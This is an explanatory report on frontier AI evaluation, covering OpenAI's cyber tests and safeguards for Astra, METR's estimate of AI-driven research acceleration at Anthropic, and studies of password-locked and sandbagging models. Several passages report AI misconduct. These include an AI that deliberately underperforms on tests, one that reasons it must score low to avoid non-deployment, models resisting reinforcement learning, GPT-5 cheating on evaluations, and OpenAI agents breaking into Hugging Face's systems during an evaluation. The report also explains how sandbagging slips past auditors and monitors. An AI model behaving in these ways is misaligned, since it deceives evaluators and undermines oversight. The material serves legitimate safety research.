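The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the search. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its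 work to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

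This finding raises doubts about OpenAI's conclusion, because both conditions for Critical concern well-protected targets. The results may differ because Irregular gave Astra less time or fewer helpers than OpenAI's experts, who let it work on the browser for up to 41 hours with dozens of helpers. The two teams may also have meant different things by "hardened", which covers many combinations of protections, as the incomplete copy of the browser shows.

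The first condition also requires success against "many" important systems, but OpenAI describes full success in detail for only two. To conclude that Astra met this condition, OpenAI had to assume that it would do as well on similar software that nobody had tested. This was a reasonable judgement, because the two systems, a browser and an operating system, are among the best-protected programs in common use. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that Astra had a very dangerous ability, but somewhat weaker evidence that the ability met every part of its definition.

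### What changed in practice

On 7 August, before it was sure whether Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger an intervention. The framework requires safeguards during development only at Critical, so OpenAI was already treating Astra much as if it had reached that level.

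Some of the changes were a response to an earlier incident rather than to the threshold. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but the break-in and the declaration came so close together that it is hard to say which of the new controls OpenAI would have introduced for the threshold alone.

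Despite the declaration, OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September because it judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to admit more defenders later. Ordinary users got a model that refuses requests for such work. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol.

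Other users noticed the change too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops.

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI released Astra and tried to withhold one of its abilities. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model, but the ability remains in the weights, so safety depends on refusals, monitoring and account checks continuing to work. OpenAI also made both decisive judgements itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

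### Recognition before proof

OpenAI had already used the High level as a precaution in biology. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for a user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High and applied the safeguards that level requires. A month earlier, it had announced stronger safeguards and more testing because its models were approaching the threshold.

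More than a year later, OpenAI still uses the same approach. It "precautionarily" treats Astra as High in biology because the model passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. In each test, OpenAI compares the model with a threshold based on how well experts did:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
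| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with such topics. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so OpenAI counts it as a success to get a cautious upper estimate. Astra would have failed the third test if refusals had counted as wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out. If the whole difference between the two columns comes from refusals, SecureBio's method would give about 86% on the third test, which is also above the threshold.

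The tests still can't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, mid-2025 models seem to have helped novices only a little. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about Astra, and that two of the tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative.

Precaution is likely to last longer in biology than it did in the Astra cyber decision. Security experts can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous pathogen, so evaluators have to rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. These leave many dangerous abilities neither demonstrated nor ruled out, and a cautious developer will keep its safeguards while that uncertainty lasts. The safeguards also affect legitimate users, such as biologists whose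 questions the model refuses.

### What the rules demand of elicitation

A threshold gives little protection if a developer can stay below it by testing badly. The main rules therefore cover how much effort a developer must put into testing.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, evaluators should approximate everything that the relevant kind of attacker could get out of the model. They should use the most capable settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also consider fine-tuning the model, because attackers could then do the same.

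Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, took a similar approach. Evaluators had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so they tested models without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to allow for the harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, thoroughly rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. To learn how hard Anthropic tried to elicit a particular model's abilities, a reader therefore needs that model's reports as well as the policy.

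The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to several developers. Signatories promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation for models that could pose large-scale risks. They have to minimise the risk of missing an ability, including the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by sandbagging. Their elicitation also has to match what potential misusers of the model could realistically achieve. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

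These standards leave room for interpretation. "State of the art" changes whenever someone publishes a better harness, and a realistic attacker's skill has to be estimated. None of the three sets a minimum token budget or number of attempts, though both can change a cyber score considerably. A fixed minimum would soon be out of date, but a developer could at least report the budget and whether the model was still improving when the budget ran out. OpenAI's system card for Astra does this in part, plotting success on one benchmark against tokens used and describing the harness, working time and helper agents in the expert tests. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capability than its evaluators saw.

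*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) compares such commitments by scoring 12 developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each. Five developers scored 0% because their frameworks did not indicate that elicitation should match what attackers can do.

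By this review's standards, elicitation is one of the better-developed parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Their overall scores were 33% and 34%, and the median across all 12 developers was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so a low total reflects a gap with practice in much older industries more than negligence. Anthropic's scores come from version 2.2 of its policy and may not apply to version 3.

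The frameworks were weaker on what happens after the first test. No developer scored above 50% for explaining how later improvements in harnesses and prompts affect its assessments, and most scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule of tests. Anthropic got full marks for its schedule, which depended on both elapsed time and increases in computing power. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes that raise the risk, such as elicitation becoming cheaper.

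Stelling and colleagues graded only what the frameworks contain, so a high score doesn't show that a developer does what it promises, or does it well. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share test results. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, sets fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, but it is unclear what would count as a violation.

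Outside evaluators can check a developer's own testing if the developer doesn't interfere with what they report. All 12 developers scored 0% for committing not to interfere. OpenAI did publish Irregular's failure to find a successful attack on a fully hardened target, which complicates OpenAI's case that Astra is Critical. A finding that made a model look more dangerous than its developer claimed would be a harder test of that openness.

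## AI-assisted AI research: an ability seen inside one company first

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. The ability at issue is AI models helping to build better ones, which worries safety researchers because each improved model could help produce the next one faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its own successor without human help. METR is concerned about what could happen well before that point, because a large acceleration could make very dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

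Only people inside a leading AI developer can see how much a model speeds up the company's progress, and researchers there also use models that the public doesn't have. Users could discover that GPT-3 did arithmetic, and anyone can test whether a model writes good code, but they couldn't have discovered this effect themselves. Anthropic therefore saw it first, and outsiders could study it only with Anthropic's permission.

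### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the report. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

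The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see at Anthropic. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

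METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. It also looked for bottlenecks that might soon slow the company down.

### Two years of progress in one

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

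On all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though some disagreed. There were reasons to expect a smaller speedup, since research usually gets harder as it advances and AI progress has depended heavily on growing amounts of compute.

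The confidence interval assumes one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of method, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend is presumably the better guide.

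The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found. METR also lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

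Anthropic had published lower estimates of its own in the system cards for two recent models. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 reported about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October.

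These models matter because a single large improvement can look like a faster rate of improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index used to rise by one point a month, then rose by 12 points in the six months after October 2025. The rate may have doubled, or one exceptional model may have added 6 points to the usual 6. After 12 months, the total rise would be 24 points if the rate had doubled, but only 18 if there had been a single jump.

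In thezvi's view, someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have said that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make that claim much harder to defend, but there are only a few of them, and the public can't run them to check their scores.

Even well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either.

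### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably comes from faster growth in inputs such as spending. They don't determine what share is due to AI, and other inputs could still have contributed even if METR is right about training compute.

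If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This estimate is rough because the 80% is a guess and Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI before October 2025.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research entirely on its own, which fits the company's own measurements. In September, Anthropic published an index that rates AI's role in each kind of research work from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from below 1% in February. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with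 a person overseeing it. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

### What the staff polls are worth

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Staff may well have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, which would overstate their overall speedup. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at 55% of the job and doesn't help with the rest, the job takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5), so the researcher is only about twice as fast overall.

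METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to this kind of question. When it surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even those estimates (METR, *Featured Research*).

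Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. That assumption is doubtful, because in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub, AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3.

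The evidence from staff and code therefore adds little to the index. It suggests that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but it doesn't show whether AI makes the company 1.3 times as fast or three times as fast.

### Anthropic's August statement and its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

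The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because 2 is, according to Naam, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. The private wording resembles OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, but Anthropic stated its conclusion publicly without that doubt. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

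Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends partly on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR's central estimate for all acceleration is about two, which reaches the threshold. That estimate implies about 1.7 for the part AI causes, which falls short, though the uncertainty is large enough to include two. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed in either case, as OpenAI has done with biology.

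Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis and its position relative to the policy. Later in November, Naam was still complaining that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and describing the threshold as one that Anthropic says it will reach soon.

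### Easily checked tasks and real research

METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing a research question is one such task, and progress there could be much slower than the index suggests. METR's estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

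Naam objects that METR's time horizons are far too long for real research, and the same objection applies to the index. Converting capability scores into time horizons gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's data on its own research tasks imply, and 41 times as long as Google's data imply. Specialists might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, but even a tenfold correction would leave the converted horizons three to four times too long.

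This is compatible with METR's finding that AI assistance speeds up research. A researcher can give a model a short task, check the result and move on. Longer tasks can be worth trying too, because a researcher who recognises a failure loses little by it. Naam's figures are better evidence against the idea that AI will soon do research alone.

His point about growth is more of a problem for METR's conclusion. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If the same was true at Anthropic, the index could have risen twice as fast without research abilities improving twice as fast. OpenAI's figures can't establish that this happened, since they come from a different company and cover only a few months. Comparable figures from Anthropic would test it directly.

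### Relying on METR's judgement

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, as many of them did. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions leave the 1.9 and its confidence interval visible, but they prevent readers from properly checking the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. They also remove the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as new information arrived.

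In thezvi's reading, METR implies that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Another evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion from the same files. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. AISI also had special access when it tested Mythos Preview, but it published how many runs succeeded and how many steps the model completed, so readers could see how the results led to its conclusion.

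McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would add to the danger by showing other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker one to withhold measurements of how large the speed-up is. KSL reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of its size. OpenAI and Google published their success rates on internal tasks without explaining how they train their models.

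Anthropic's interests could bias its choices toward making progress look either faster or slower. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress could attract investors as easily as it could alarm regulators. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, while thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report. A less drastic option would be to give a second evaluator the same access. If that evaluator independently reached a similar estimate, the public would have more reason to trust it, even if the evidence stayed confidential.

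## Models trained to hide an ability: tests of elicitation with a known answer

A second evaluator at Anthropic could repeat METR's estimate, but two evaluators can agree and still miss the same ability. Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so a measured elicitation gap is only a lower bound.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases in which elicitation had missed an ability, such as some language models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In 2024 they therefore created their own cases by training models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. Because entering the password showed what each model could do, they could measure how much a method had missed.

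By one definition, an ability is hidden from a person if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. The same ability can therefore be hidden from an outside tester but not from the researcher who set the password.

### How a password-locked model works

To make a password-locked model, the researchers need a strong model and a weak one. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was a Pythia model with 1 billion. They fine-tuned the strong model to give good answers when a problem included the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.

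A simple way to score an elicitation method is the share of the hidden performance it recovers:

R = (E − W) / (S − W)

where W is the locked model's score without the password, S is its score with the password, and E is its score after elicitation. If a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and a method raises the score to 42%, then R = 32/40, or 80%.

The team locked models on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU. It used different problems for locking, elicitation and the final test, so a model couldn't score well by remembering answers.

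### Recovering the ability from examples

Fine-tuning on good solutions worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the training must have revealed an ability it already had.

MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, whereas every line of a written program shows the model what a good answer looks like.

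When the team locked a model on both programming and mathematics, examples from one restored performance on the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, though those locks were of lower quality. Examples from a subject outside the lock were much less effective.

Fine-tuning fell short in two cases. On the task of explaining mistakes, the model never reached the score it got when given the password if it was trained on reference explanations. It came very close when trained on the strong model's own answers, so the reference explanations were probably hard for it to imitate.

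Poor examples were the other problem. The team tried solutions written by Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. After training, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. This matters for dangerous abilities because a model may become better at a task than anyone who could write examples of that task. The researchers apply the same criticism to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

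### Recovering the ability from rewards

Evaluators can try reinforcement learning when nobody can write good examples but someone can recognise a good answer. In one version, the locked model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers train it on the 64 best attempts. They repeat this 50 times.

How well the method works depends on how often the locked model is right to begin with. If it solves 30% of the problems, a round yields about 192 correct answers, more than enough to fill the 64 places. If it solves one in a thousand, just over half the rounds contain no correct answer, and the model trains almost entirely on mistakes. Sun and colleagues had the same difficulty with their robot puzzles.

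Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the weak model was good enough. It did worse in mathematics, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could solve almost none of the problems. Reinforcement learning failed when a model was locked to produce random text. Starting with some examples of middling quality often gave better results in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

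These successes may overstate how well reinforcement learning elicits hidden abilities. The researchers had trained the weak model to attempt each task, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to build on. A model with a naturally hidden ability might not produce any correct answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can fail to elicit an ability from a model trained to resist it, although fine-tuning on examples quickly restored the ability.

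### A stronger lock and a wider range of methods

A password lock that is too easy to remove can make a weak elicitation method look effective. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore used circuit-breaking to build a lock that is harder to remove. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which also uses models locked this way, explains that ordinary locking trains only the model's output to depend on the password, while circuit-breaking also changes the model's internal representations.

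Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Activation steering means altering a model's internal signals while it runs, as Karvonen did to make a small chess model play better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the true ability of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

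So whether elicitation works depends on the task as well as the method. An evaluator who tried prompts only on multiple-choice questions would conclude that prompting was enough, and then miss the hidden ability to write code.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to a model raised the scores of password-locked models and of models prompted to underperform. Noise never improved the locked models when the password was present. Perhaps noise disrupts the trained underperformance more easily than the underlying ability. Single trials on the models prompted to underperform were less consistent. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these trials gave a larger improvement than noise ever gave without that instruction.

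An evaluator can also write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. This takes no training or examples, and in the 2026 work on attention heads it recovered part of the hidden performance. The table gives only a rough ranking of the methods, because the studies used different models and locks.

| Method | Task | Hidden performance recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Multiple choice | The actual ability, with either lock | Hofstätter and colleagues |
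| Prompting | Writing code, circuit-broken model | Failed to elicit it | Hofstätter and colleagues |
| Activation steering | Multiple choice | Failed to elicit it | Hofstätter and colleagues |
| Activation steering | Writing code, circuit-broken model | Failed to elicit it | Hofstätter and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | Programming and mathematics | Nearly all, and often most of it from one example | Greenblatt and colleagues |
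| Fine-tuning on good examples | Multiple choice | Most, from a few hundred examples | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | Explaining mistakes | Part, with a large gap remaining | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | All four tasks | Part, however many examples | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Programming and explaining mistakes | Most, if the locked model was right often enough | Greenblatt and colleagues |
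| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Less, because the locked model was rarely right | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Adding noise | Several benchmarks | Higher scores, by varying amounts | *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* |

### Abilities that are hidden by accident

GPT-3's arithmetic and the chess skill of OpenAI's models were latent, but nobody had trained the models to hide them. Training probably brings out deliberately hidden abilities more easily than abilities like these. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. In chess, the format of the game and the apparent skill of the players both mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they had trained their models to do each task well with the password, so the good behaviour may have been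 unusually easy to elicit.

Another concern is that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, which more fine-tuning can easily undo. To test this, the team trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models trained with this lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models given it afterwards, but the number was still small and all the models unlocked in the end. This is reassuring, but the task was very simple and the models had only 18 million parameters.

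Very little training also seems to be enough to bring out some natural abilities, as in the experiment with a single mathematics problem. But such studies can count only the abilities that training did bring out. If others need much more effort, researchers would tend to record them as absent.

Locked models are less useful for studying prompting as a way to elicit abilities. Users found GPT-3's arithmetic and the chess skill by changing only the prompt, because no one had trained those models to do badly without a particular phrase. Prompting may therefore reach a natural ability more easily than a locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models unsuitable for testing clever prompts, because they made no special effort to protect the locks against such prompts.

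These experiments also leave out much of what real attackers could do. A password shows what the model can do with the right prompt, but attackers could also give it new tools, a better harness or a long training run. The hacking exercises showed that these can add a great deal to what a model can do.

### Abilities that a model withholds

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which reviews evidence of scheming by AI models, describes two early experiments:

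- In one, the researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, though it answered correctly under other instructions.
- In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

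The first experiment shows that a model can underperform on request. The second is closer to a model hiding an ability for its own ends, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason for hiding the ability. Neither experiment shows that a model would hide an ability without such a setup.

A password-locked model follows a rule that its makers trained into it. It has no goal of hiding its ability and need not reason about the test. A model that sandbags strategically might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the strategy. But its abilities might also be harder to elicit if it adapts to the evaluator's efforts. Locked models can show whether a method works in a favourable case. If a method fails on them, evaluators have little reason to trust it on a model that sandbags strategically.

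### Looking for sandbagging without knowing the answer

Recovering a hidden ability is easier than telling whether a model was hiding one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection in an exercise led by AISI, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

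The red team deliberately made the models hard to classify. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train them. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train them. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Actually sandbagging? | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
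|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them and two with training. Calling all five ordinary would have been right for three. Before it could train the models, the team was confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

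The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because it could win only by giving sandbaggers at least 90% and ordinary models no more than 50%. The sample is also so small that someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result isn't strong evidence that the methods were worse than guessing. It does show that a capable team with several weeks of working time could be badly wrong.

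The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round, in which the red team made little effort to mislead. In 40 person-hours, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers, suspected the other and raised no false alarms, so its methods had some value against easy cases.

In the main game, prompting misled the team because it often raised ordinary models' scores as much as sandbaggers'. Linear probes, which Karvonen used to read a chess model's internal representation of the board, worked better. They detected signs of deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false positives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

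Training on one correct example was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, which led the team to change its mind about that model. In a later analysis, it also raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the hacking exercises, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. The team had run out of time to try this during the game. Training on examples from other tests was less reliable, and training the models not to refuse requests did not recover any of the hidden ability.

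The main problem with using training for detection is that ordinary models improve too. Under the rules, a model counted as sandbagging if the password raised its score by at least 10 points on some test. But training on one example raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and an ordinary model used for comparison gained 10 points on a reasoning test. A gain of that size after training could therefore come from either a sandbagging model or an ordinary one. The problem was worse in noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so any model could copy the moves from one winning game.

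Oak's result also shows that the "known answer" in these experiments is not exact. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so R, the share recovered by training, was about 2.7, when it was expected to be at most 1. Training may have taught Oak something new or brought out ability that the password missed. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which tends to inflate the measured gain.

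Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task itself even when no one suspects sandbagging. An evaluator can then find out what a model can do without knowing why its first score was low. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same Llama model. The two rounds covered ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

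### METR's check of GPT-5

METR looked for strategic underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. It relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI allowed in some of the tests. The auditing game couldn't test this method. The red team had trained its models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR reviewed 789 runs with a monitor based on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that the review caught many cases of cheating, so GPT-5 evidently didn't hide all its unwelcome reasoning.

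The monitor found no sandbagging in 789 GPT-5 runs, but how much this rules out depends on how many cases the monitor would miss. If the runs were a fair sample and the monitor caught every case, GPT-5 probably sandbagged in fewer than 0.4% of runs. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 4%. Even a low overall rate might not be reassuring if the model sandbagged only on the most dangerous tasks.

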